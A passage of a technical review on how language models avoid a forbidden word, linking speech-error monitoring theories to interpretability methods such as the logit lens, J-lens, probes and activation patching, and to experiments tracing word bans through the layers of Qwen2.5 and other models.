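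Brain recordings haven't settled the matter either. *The neural basis of error detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) simulated conflict in an attention task and reproduced the timing of a negative wave that appears on the scalp after errors. Researchers trace the wave to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the front of the brain, and find it after spoken errors as well as wrong button presses. Roelofs argues that this region adjusts control and does not measure conflict. In one of his experiments, the region was more active on neutral trials than on trials where all the information pointed to the same answer, although neither kind involved conflicting responses.

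The *Journal of Cognition* published much of this argument in September 2020. Gauvin and Hartsuiker judged that the evidence clearly counts against the perceptual loop, and based their own model on conflict. Nozari argued that speakers need several kinds of monitor, and that Roelofs's version isn't comprehension-based because it lacks conscious, deliberate checking. Roelofs (2020) replied in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* that a monitor is comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system. His definition is more useful for language models because researchers can apply it without settling whether anything is conscious, by testing whether the same components process a word in the prompt and a word that the model is about to write.

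### Predicting the result of a movement

Forward-model theories come from research on how people control movement. When the brain prepares a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will sound and feel like. A mismatch between the prediction and the result signals an error. In DIVA, the most detailed model of this kind, the comparison needs feedback from an actual movement, so DIVA can't explain how people catch errors before they start to speak.

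Hickok's HSFC model adds an internal check. A selected word activates both a motor program and a representation of how the word should sound. As the correct motor program gains strength, it inhibits that representation. If the wrong program becomes active, the representation stays active, and this activity is the error signal.

The check works only if the speaker has separate representations for producing and perceiving the same thing. Nozari finds this plausible for speech sounds but knows of no evidence for two separate sets of words or sentence structures. Pickering and Garrod extend the idea to every level of language, but even if they are right, a mismatch shows only that the output differs from the plan. The model would need another way to recognise that a phrase is taboo.

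### Slips without an editor

When people swap the first sounds of two words, the result is a real phrase more often than expected by chance. "Barn door" becomes "darn bore" more readily than "bad game" becomes "gad bame". Psychologists call this lexical bias, and for fifty years they have argued over whether it shows that speakers remove nonwords before saying them.

Gary Dell's model explains why nonword slips are rarer without a step that removes them. In the model, activation flows from words to sounds and also back from sounds to words. If "d" becomes active too early in "barn door", it combines with "-arn", and these sounds activate the word "darn". That word then strengthens its own sounds, which makes the slip more likely. "Gad" and "bame" have no word units to return the activation, so their sounds are not strengthened in this way.

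In 1975, Baars, Motley and MacKay demonstrated the bias toward slips that form real words, and they favored an editor as the explanation. *Articulatory evidence for feedback and competition in speech production* (McMillan, Corley and Lickley, 2009) recounts that their target pairs were themselves nonwords. A slip could turn "feep kive" into the real words "keep five", or "feeb kise" into the nonwords "keeb fise". People made more of the slips that produced words when the rest of the list included real words, but not when the list contained only nonwords. Baars and his colleagues reasoned that an editor checks whether a planned phrase consists of real words, but has no reason to do so when the task contains none. Automatic feedback, by contrast, should operate with both lists.

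Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen repeated the comparison in 2005 with better controls. Context again had an effect, but it changed the number of word slips rather than nonword slips, as in the 1975 experiment. They concluded that feedback creates a bias toward words from the start, and that when a list contains only nonwords, the monitor adapts and suppresses words. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, describes a similar pattern but says that real words in the list increased the number of word slips. Without a neutral list for comparison, no one can tell whether the nonword list lowered the number or the list with real words raised it. A study of language models has the same problem if it lacks a suitable prompt for measuring how likely a word would have been without the ban.

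Nooteboom and Quené looked for the editor in the slips that people began and then broke off. They pooled eight experiments:

| | Completed exchanges | Interrupted exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Would produce real words | 234 | 172 |
| Would produce nonwords | 132 | 177 |

Speakers broke off 57 per cent of the nonword slips they had begun, but only 42 per cent of the word slips, which suggests a monitor that catches nonwords more easily. They had also begun more word slips than nonword slips, 406 against 309, as feedback predicts. But covert repairs, made before anyone spoke, could have produced some of that difference, so the totals can't prove that feedback played a part. Nooteboom and Quené concluded from these figures and two further experiments that both monitoring and feedback contribute.

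Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011), in *Error biases in inner and overt speech*, found the bias even when people recited tongue twisters silently. In their first experiment, participants were about 2.3 times as likely to report a sound substitution if it made a real word. The bias vanished in a second experiment where half the items were nonwords, which again suggests an editor that adapts to the task. However, the first experiment recorded only 77 slips of the relevant kind in 6,144 recitations.

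Because slips are rare, McMillan and colleagues measured how the tongue touched the roof of the mouth instead of counting errors. Seven speakers wore an artificial palate with 62 sensors while they said pairs of nonwords. Their tongue contact for the first consonants was closer to that of the competing consonant when exchanging the two would have made real words. Even a pronunciation that sounded correct could therefore be partly shaped by the competing consonant. This is good evidence that candidates compete by degrees and that real words have an advantage, but it is not evidence that anything detected the competing consonant.

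Feedback alone can't explain why taboo slips should be rare, because taboo words are real words and feedback would make them more likely too. A theory without an editor would also need the assumption that years of avoiding such words have weakened their activation or strengthened competing words.

### From speech to layers

Most language models, including Qwen, are transformers, networks in which each token passes through the layers once, from first to last. Layer 24 can't send a candidate back to layer 3, so processing a single token involves no literal inner loop and no two-way flow of activation like that in Dell's model, although later layers may do similar work to earlier ones.

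When the model processes later tokens, it has only partial access to its earlier activations, because attention at each layer reads the previous layer's output at earlier positions. A candidate that first appeared at layer 24 is therefore available to later positions only from layer 25 onward. The written token, by contrast, enters the network again at the first layer, much as speakers hear their own voices.

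If "Paris" is a single token and first becomes a candidate where the answer begins, a check at the next position comes too late. Such a check could help if "Paris" had already formed at the word "France", or if the forbidden name took several tokens and the model could break off partway. Within one position, the number of remaining layers matters as milliseconds matter to a speaker. If "Paris" takes the lead at layer 20 of 28, eight layers can still respond to it, compared with only one if it takes the lead at layer 27.

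The perceptual loop and the forward models are both versions of the editing account. Conflict monitoring combines editing with competition, because candidates compete and another process responds to how close the competition is. A bias built into generation could work through competition or diversion.

| Theory of speech | What to look for in a network | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
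| Perceptual loop | A separate checking process that reads a finished candidate. The components that recognise a forbidden word in the prompt also respond to the model's own candidate, and a push against the word follows. | Disabling those components leaves the suppression unchanged. |
| Conflict monitoring | A signal that grows as the gap between the two leading candidates shrinks, whatever the words mean, and that alters later processing. | The signal depends on which word is leading and not on the size of its lead. |
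| Forward model | A prediction of the coming output, held separately from the candidate itself, and a signal when the two differ. | No separate prediction exists, or changing it has no effect on the output. |
| Generation without an editor | A bias built into generation. The forbidden word receives less support, or its rivals more, and no component responds to its rise. | Artificially raising the word in a middle layer provokes a stronger push against it in later layers. |

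## How can researchers see a word that a model has not said?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number in its residual stream, at every layer and every token. Interpreting these numbers is hard because no single number stands for a word such as "Paris".

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step (rescaling, then multiplying by the unembedding matrix W) to the stream h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

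logit lens = W · norm(h(ℓ))

These are the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, gives an example in which a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma received the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In lower layers, the lens showed vague continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. The model did not have to write "spider", but it needed the concept to get from webs to eight legs.

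The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes tokens in the same directions as the last layer. This is roughly true of late layers but much less true of early ones, where the readings are often gibberish. If the lens doesn't show "Paris" at layer 8, the word may be absent or encoded in a form the lens can't read.

The tuned lens tries to fix this by learning a translation for each layer:

tuned lens = W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

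Researchers adjust the matrix A and the vector b until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting what the model will write, but less suited to finding a word it won't write. Suppose an early layer already contains enough information to predict the answer "the city on the Seine". A well-trained tuned lens will show "the" from that layer onward, even if "Paris" is also strongly active. The lens could therefore hide a candidate that ranked first and later dropped, making editing look like diversion.

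### What an activation tends to make the model say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that found "orange" inside a model copying a sentence about a painting, introduced another correction in July 2026. The Anthropic researchers calculated how a tiny change in the stream at one layer and position would change the final stream, both at that position and at later ones. Mathematicians call the table of such rates of change a Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final stream for each unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. The rates differ from text to text, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

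J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions with t′ ≥ t

J-lens = W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Averaging should preserve a general tendency to say a word and cancel effects specific to one passage. But it also means that a high score reflects what such an activation does in typical text, which may differ from what it does in the current prompt.

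In its plain-language summary, Anthropic describes the J-lens as finding, for each word, the activity that makes Claude more likely to say it "at some point in the future", not necessarily as the next word. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside expert reviews that Anthropic published. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has already retrieved "basketball" by the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. The J-lens can detect "basketball" at that point because the retrieved fact affects later words. In Anthropic's tests, a version that counts only effects on the current token does just slightly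 better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from counting effects on later tokens.

The J-lens is therefore better at showing that a word is active than at showing that the model was about to say it. If "Paris" ranks first in a J-lens reading where the answer begins, the model may have been about to answer "Paris", or it may only have been likely to mention the city two sentences later.

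The Anthropic researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model needed a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. In one example, the intermediate word was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58 per cent of the network, then showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network.

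The J-lens did best on all six kinds of prompt, though on two of them it beat the logit lens only modestly. The tuned lens did worst overall, and it recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt where the next token was a full stop or a line break. When the researchers instead scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst through most of the network.

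Nanda explains why a Jacobian should reveal intermediate words that a trained translation misses. The translation learns whatever usually accompanies an activation, including results that later layers have not yet computed. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation, so that effect is closer to what the stream already contains.

### Three bands of layers

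In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are mostly noise through about the first 38% of the model's depth, which the Anthropic researchers call the sensory band. From about 38% to 92%, in the workspace band, the readings show abstract concepts, often unspoken, that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the motor band, they show the token that the model is about to write.

The middle band holds little at a time. About 25 of the vectors that the J-lens assigns to tokens are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream. Many of those tokens are near-synonyms. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them showed up at any one comma.

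Several statistics change at the borders of the bands. For example, the J-lens almost never shows the next token in the early layers, shows it slightly more often in the middle ones, and shows it much more often at the end. But these statistics come from the lens, so the early border might only mark where the lens starts to work. The researchers therefore also ran a test without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the stream changed gradually with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's processing does seem to change there, though the researchers leave open whether the early layers hold words that the lens can't read.

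The late border matters more for forbidden words, because concepts that a model keeps active but doesn't write tend to drop out of the readings in the last layers. "Edly" replaced "orange" because those layers mainly represent the next token, and there is no reason to think that any process rejected "orange". A graph in which "Paris" peaks in the middle layers and vanishes in the last few could show the same routine change.

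### Objections to the J-lens

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, objects to these bands in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. Hoel mainly criticizes the comparison with theories of consciousness, but some of the criticism concerns the instrument. The Anthropic researchers concede that they drew the late border "somewhat post-hoc", that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band, and that the logit lens captures much of the same structure. Hoel cites an outside analysis of open models, apparently run with Anthropic's code, that doesn't show three sharp blocks, but acknowledges that the analysis is early and not an exact replication.

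The best evidence so far comes from Nanda and two colleagues, who built a J-lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from only 25 passages. They found somewhat similar but less clean blocks, with four or five overlapping bands in total. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a format that the J-lens can partly read, but he is not persuaded by every detail of the bands. Researchers who study a forbidden word in another model should therefore locate the borders in that model rather than assume they fall at 38 and 92.

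The rest of the replication also had mixed results. Two of Anthropic's tests, on multilingual prompts and typing errors, clearly worked. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda's team thinks its own errors or a weaker model may be the cause. On questions that combine two facts, the team could change the answer by swapping the intermediate word, but swapping the answer itself worked better. The team suspects that its questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions in the stream are closely related. This complicates the running example here, because a prompt about the capital of France might slightly raise the reading for "Paris" just by mentioning France.

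A self-described beginner reports a more negative result in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This mostly agrees with Anthropic's study, in which the J-lens was also worst at that task. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is more troubling because that should be its strength. However, these models are tiny by current standards, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the experiments used at most 150 passages.

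The same experiments showed that common words and punctuation can make the J-lens look better than it is. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J, the J-lens appeared to win at seven of the 11 layers, but its top guesses were commas, spaces and other filler, which score well because they are so frequent. A reading for "Paris" therefore means more if it clearly exceeds the reading for another city whose name is about as common.

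Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and thinks it will be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Its results can also depend heavily on how researchers use it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether J-lens readings from just before a model's answer could predict that the model would produce a certain marker. Anthropic's way of scoring the readings reached a median of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based on a longer list of words reached 0.717. Choosing which words to look for is easy when the forbidden output is a single word such as "Paris", but much harder when it is a whole subject.

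Even a single forbidden word is hard to detect if it takes several tokens. On a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext". The Anthropic researchers therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that led up to it without containing it, and the researchers averaged the model's activity just before the word would have appeared. The template lens found "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

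Some of a model's internal content may not take the form of words. *No Space Like J-Space*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic called antra, who argues that the J-lens can show only what the model could put into words. A tendency that makes thousands of tokens slightly more or less likely, such as a style, never ranks high in the lens's output. Antra adds that a lens fitted on 128-token passages misses processes that operate only over longer stretches. The Anthropic researchers also say that well-practised behaviour can bypass the representations their lens reveals, so if a model has learned to avoid a word automatically, the lens may not show the avoidance.

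Averaging may also hide a short-lived candidate, such as a word that leads for three layers at one position under an unusual instruction. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the procedure favours directions whose effects persist across tokens and recur across contexts, and the effects of such a word do neither. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the effects are concentrated within the same position and at a few special positions, and proposes discarding the weaker ones as noise. Whether the method works can also depend on the choice of target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the standard recipe fails on models that pass the stream through the same layers repeatedly, but that it worked once the researchers measured effects on a different stage of the computation.

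### Training a detector

A linear probe doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Researchers collect activations from many runs, label them (for instance, "the model goes on to answer Paris" or "it answers something else"), and train a simple classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. Researchers can also use a probe to look for things that no single word expresses, such as an intention to refuse.

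*J-Space* notes that a successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the label in its training examples. If every "Paris" example names Paris in the prompt, a probe that detects the name will look like one that detects the plan to say it.

A probe with thousands of weights can learn even meaningless labels. Researchers measure how easily it does so with a control task. They give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. An accuracy of 95 per cent on the real labels, for example, would mean little if the probe also reached 90 per cent on the arbitrary ones, and much more if it reached only 55 per cent.

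### Why a falling curve is not enough

Suppose a lens works perfectly and shows "Paris" in the lead at one layer and behind at a later one. At the first layer "Paris" has a logit of 6, its only serious rival has 4, and its probability is

exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)) = 0.88

At the later layer, "Paris" has a logit of 9 and the rival has 11, so the probability of "Paris" is 0.12. The curve falls sharply even though the logit for "Paris" rose by 3. This could happen without any component pushing against the word, because the rival's logit rose more. The last row of the table shows what a push against "Paris" would look like, and the probability there is also 0.12.

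| | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of the rival | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Later layer, if the rival gains more | 9 | 11 | 0.12 |
| Later layer, if "Paris" loses support | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

A graph of the word's rank would have the same problem, since "Paris" drops from first to second in both cases. Plotting the logits distinguishes the two cases, but a logit can fall even when no layer has removed anything. Every lens rescales the stream before reading it, roughly by dividing it by its overall length. If later layers double that length by adding material unrelated to "Paris", the logit-lens score for "Paris" halves.

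### Finding the push

Direct logit attribution, the method that Rana used, avoids this problem because it measures what each component adds. If a component adds the vector c to the stream, its share of the final logit for token v is

share = w(v) · c / s

where w(v) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, with any fixed weights of the final rescaling included, and s is the factor by which the model divides the stream at the end. Researchers take s from the actual run and treat it as fixed. A negative share means that the component wrote against the word. The shares for the rival matter too, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

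Direct logit attribution counts only direct effects on the output. Suppose a component at layer 10 responds to the ban by stopping later layers from retrieving "Paris". Its measured contribution may be close to zero, because it lowers the score for "Paris" only through those later layers. The method is therefore good at finding late suppression but can easily miss early diversion, and a study that uses it alone will tend to place the suppression late in the network.

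Activation patching can detect indirect effects as well. Researchers run the model with and without the ban, save an activation from one run, and insert it at the same place in the other. They then measure how far the outcome moves. If D is the logit of "Paris" minus that of its rival, the share of the effect that the patch undoes is

restored share = (D with patch − D with ban) / (D without ban − D with ban)

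In an invented example, D is 5 without the ban and −3 with it. If replacing the output of one attention layer in the banned run raises D to 3, the patch restores 6 of the 8 lost points, or 75 per cent, and "Paris" leads again.

The Anthropic researchers used a more precise version of this method. They swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the stream and left the rest unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about the web-spinning animal, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps often fail. *J-Space* reports that in a set of tests like replacing France with China, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

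A patch can also succeed without showing which component suppressed the word. For example, replacing the whole stream at the last layer restores "Paris" completely because the new stream already contains the answer. Nanda raises a similar worry about experiments that add or remove a word's vector, since they may simply make the model more or less likely to say that word. Researchers can check for this by applying the same patch to a prompt that bans "Paris" but asks for the capital of Italy. If the model now answers "Paris", the patch is probably adding the word rather than undoing its suppression.

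### What would count as editing

To show editing, researchers need three findings from the same runs. First, "Paris" must rank first at some layer, at the position where the model would have said it, in a readout that tracks the next token. Second, a later component must contribute negatively to the logit for "Paris", and more negatively than it does without the ban. Third, undoing that component's response to the ban must restore "Paris".

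Each finding alone could have an explanation other than editing. A word can lose its lead because a rival gained. A component can have a negative share on every prompt, including those without a ban. A patch can bring back a word that had never led, by undoing an early diversion. The third finding is also the easiest to miss when editing does occur, because disabling one component may lead another to take over the suppression.

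Together, the three findings still don't rule out competition. To do that, researchers need to reduce the signal for "Paris" in the earlier layers and check whether the later push weakens.

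## What happens, layer by layer, when a model is told not to say a word?

The example of a model that must not answer "Paris" comes from the most direct attempt so far to follow a banned word through a network. Rana published the study in January 2026 and replaced it in November with a corrected version. Some of the errors affected the measurements that matter most here, including a logit lens that rescaled the stream twice at the last layer and patching that reused stored activations altered by earlier patches. Rana reran every experiment, so figures quoted from the January version are out of date.

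### How strongly a prompt calls for a word

Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word. Some were incomplete idioms, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ____". Others asked for facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or for common sense, such as what people do to paper with scissors. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the expected word, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction, for a total of 40,000.

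A ban has little to do if the word was never a likely answer. Rana therefore measured "semantic pressure", the probability that the model would answer with the word if nobody had banned it:

P₀ = Σ p(v) · q(v)

Here v ranges over the spellings of the word, with or without capitals and a leading space. The first factor, p(v), is the probability that the answer begins with that spelling. The second, q(v), is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". No answer can begin with two of these spellings, so the sum is a probability.

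| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that contained the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

Rana summarised the relationship with a logistic curve:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The curve climbs from 5 per cent at a pressure of 0 to 45 per cent at a pressure of 1, so even when the model would otherwise be certain to say the word, the ban should work slightly more often than not. The observed rate rises less evenly than the curve. It hardly changes between pressures of 0.4 and 0.8 and then doubles. About three-quarters of the prompts lie in the lowest or the highest range, so the middle of the curve is based on relatively few prompts. Individual prompts also vary widely around the curve.

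### The last six layers

For the internal measurements, Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model used the banned word when it always picked the most probable token. It did for 624 prompts (the failures) and did not for 1,876 (the successes). Among prompts with similar pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by 63 percentage points less in the failures than in the successes.

Rana then read the stream with the logit lens at the position where the answer begins, across all 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27). With the ban in place, the word does not show up before layer 22. Its average probability then peaks near layer 25 and falls in the successes, but keeps climbing to the end in the failures.

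The word may have been present in the early layers even though the logit lens didn't detect it there. The lens is unreliable in those layers, and a banned concept can be active at other positions, as Ramnauth and Scassellati found in three other models.

The curve for the successes is an average over many prompts, so although it looks as if the word forms and is then removed, this may not happen in most runs, or in any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average probability at layer 25 is 0.3. The word might have a probability of 0.3 in every run and never rank first in any of them. Or it might have a probability near 1 in three runs out of ten and near 0 in the rest, in which case it formed and disappeared only in those three. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count the runs in which the word ranked first at some layer and was then missing from the answer.

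A similar curve can also appear when the model has not been told to avoid anything. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, classification tasks in which the labels on the worked examples could override the meaning of the text. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the logit lens showed the right answer in nearly every case. By layer 14, it showed the right answer in none of the cases with misleading labels and in only 49 per cent of the control cases. Activation patching confirmed that the upper layers helped to cause the failures.

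### What the last layer adds

Direct logit attribution shows what the components were writing while the curve rose and fell. These are Rana's averages for layer 27, with the ban in place, on prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8:

| Contribution to the banned word's logit | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Sum | +8.5 | +11.7 |

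Attention lowers the banned word's score in both groups, and slightly more in the successes. The feed-forward part raises the score in both groups, but less in the successes. The difference between the groups is about seven times as large for the feed-forward part as for attention. If the rival answers were equally strong in the two groups, the total gap of 3.2 would make the odds of the banned word about 24 times higher in the failures, and the feed-forward difference alone would make them 16 times higher.

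The sum for the successes is more surprising, because the last layer adds 8.5 to the banned word's logit at the stage where the lens shows its probability falling. Either the rivals' logits rise by more, or the rescaling of the stream accounts for the drop. Rana measured contributions only to the banned word's own logit, not to its lead over a rival, so the differences between the table's columns are more informative than the signs.

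Those differences suggest that a successful ban mainly reduces the support for the word. The two groups had nearly identical contributions at this layer without the ban, but the feed-forward push was smaller in the successes when the ban was present. Part of this is true by definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the banned word ends up with a high logit, which some parts of the model must produce. But the gap didn't have to be in the last few layers or mostly in the feed-forward parts.

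### Putting back the state without the ban

To test causation, Rana took 250 prompts, 50 from each range of pressure, split evenly between failures and successes. Each test reran a prompt with the ban but replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the answer position only, with the stream from the run without the ban. The table shows how much the replacement changed the banned word's probability, in percentage points.

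| Stream replaced after layer | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
| 18 to 19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20 to 23 | +1 to +6 | −5 to −14 |
| 24 to 25 | +2 to +7 | −14 to −15 |
| 26 to 27 | +24 to +38 | −11 to −14 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the stream after it necessarily restores the probability the word had without the ban. The figure of 38 is therefore the average amount by which the ban lowered that probability in these successes.

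The replacement after layer 25 puts the answer position into the state it would have had without the ban, with only two layers left. The feed-forward parts process each position separately, so the ban can then affect the answer only through attention in layers 26 and 27. The word still recovers at most 7 of the 38 points, so those two layers can evidently produce most of the suppression by themselves.

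This counts against a simple version of the diversion account, in which the ban works by steering the answer position toward another response early on. Diversion could still happen elsewhere. In Rana's prompts the ban comes before the question, so the network may prepare an alternative while it processes the question, and attention in late layers may then copy it to the answer position. The replacement also creates a hybrid state that never occurs naturally, which the last layers may process differently from an ordinary one.

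When Rana replaced the attention output of a single layer and left the rest of the stream alone, the probability changed by at most 10 points. No single layer's attention at this position is indispensable, at least on average, because the other layers can still bring in information about the ban.

In the failures, by contrast, putting back the state without the ban made the word less likely, so the ban had made it more likely. This is not typical of failures in general. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures came from the highest range of pressure, but the patching sample drew equally from all five ranges. It therefore contained a much larger share of failures at low pressure, where the ban tends to backfire. Across the full set, the ban raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. In another 40 per cent of failures, it lowered the probability by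 more than 10 points, but not enough to prevent the word, and in the remaining third it changed little.

Rana found no support for the idea that a ban backfires because the model attends too much to the banned word and too little to "do not". The model attended more to the banned word than to the negation in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes.

### Why the same layers suggest both editing and competition

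The lens readings suggest a sequence in which the word rises and then disappears. The component figures show two opposing pushes in the same part of the network. The feed-forward parts push toward the banned word at every layer from 22 to 27, with or without the ban, in both successes and failures. Attention pushes away from it in layers 25 to 27, more strongly with the ban than without it. Successes and failures differ in the strength of each push. Two such pushes can produce the peak and fall in the lens readings even if neither responds to the other.

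The results meet only some of the requirements for editing. Average probabilities don't establish that the word ranked first in any successful run. Attention in the last layers opposes the word more strongly under the ban, as editing requires. Restoring the whole stream brings the word back, but restoring one layer's attention mostly does not, so Rana has not isolated a component whose response to the ban keeps the word out.

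Rana did not test whether weakening the word's signal shrinks the late push against it, which would separate the two accounts. The patched runs offer a convenient way to test the reverse. Putting the stream from the run without the ban into layer 25 should usually strengthen the word's signal, and if attention in layers 26 and 27 then pushed harder against it, that would favour editing. For now, the component figures fit competition more naturally, because they show opposing pushes of varying size and no sign that one depends on the other.

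These results come from one model with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, giving one-word answers. For words of several tokens, Rana traced only the first token, although the main results held for the 1,071 prompts where the word's usual spelling is a single token. A longer answer gives a model more ways to avoid a banned word, and the decision may come well before the position where the word would have appeared.

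### Other models

No one seems to have repeated Rana's layer trace in another model. The nearest comparison is *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models on 648 negated prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ____". With the "not", the models preferred the right answer to the wrong one only 45 to 58 per cent of the time, against more than 90 per cent without it. Adding the "not" moved the logits in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of cases, but often not far enough to make the models prefer the right answer.

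Zhou and colleagues then blocked attention in the later layers so that the last position could attend only to itself and the first token. This improved accuracy in all six models, for example from 51 to 68 per cent in Llama-3.1 and from 58 to 65 per cent in Qwen2.5. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers report results for the best starting layer in each model. Still, late attention in these models promoted the wrong answer, whereas in Rana's experiment it opposed the banned word.

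In Llama-3.1-8B, attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32, mattered most. The researchers read its output with the logit lens and had another language model label the words whose scores it raised or lowered. In more than 80 per cent of examples, it raised the scores of words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30 per cent, it lowered the scores of words for the thing negated. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models mostly construct an alternative and only secondarily suppress the original. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, however, because far more words count as "not in Asia" than as "in Asia", which made them easier for the labelling model to find.

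These results may differ from Rana's because the tasks differ. The correct completion of a negated statement is a member of some other category, while "do not say Paris" rules out a word that is still the correct answer. It may also matter that the two models Zhou and colleagues examined most closely were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters a real ban, "do not mention X". They put up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the ban and the point where they measured the word's probability. They also disabled attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer, one at a time to find which ones affected that probability. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word, those in layers 8 to 16 had effects in both directions,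 and those from layer 20 onward had little effect. Rana found almost the reverse, with the decisive differences in the last layers.

However, their prompts rarely called for the banned word at the point of measurement, so late layers had no strong candidate to stop. They also calculated the rebound, the rise in the word's probability after the ban, relative to the prompts with the most text between the ban and the point of measurement. A word is often more probable just after the prompt mentions it than a thousand tokens later, whether or not it was banned. The mention account therefore explains much of what Mann and colleagues call rebound.

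For larger models, the evidence covers only behaviour, not what happens inside them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on short essays with up to 12 rules each. When the only rule was to avoid a certain word, the models obeyed 98 per cent of the time. With eight or more rules, they still avoided the word 87 per cent of the time, while performance on most other kinds of rule collapsed. A short essay about renewable energy can usually do without any one word, so the pressure to use the banned word was probably low, and the 2 per cent failure rate is close to the 5 per cent that Rana found at low pressure. The study doesn't show how large models behave when the banned word is the obvious answer.

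### Three ways of forbidding words in Taboo

In Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess but can't use the forbidden words on the card. Because the forbidden words are the obvious clues, every card creates the kind of pressure Rana measured, but the descriptions can take many forms. *Don't Say It!* gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and asked for descriptions of up to 30 words. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without its written reasoning.

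They forbade the words at three depths. The first was a prompt that listed the words and also banned others with the same root.

The second was to block tokens during generation, which they did in two ways. One method banned in advance every token that overlapped with the stem of a forbidden word. This was crude. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian, the method blocked 2,171 tokens. The other method let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and went back and tried again if the word was forbidden.

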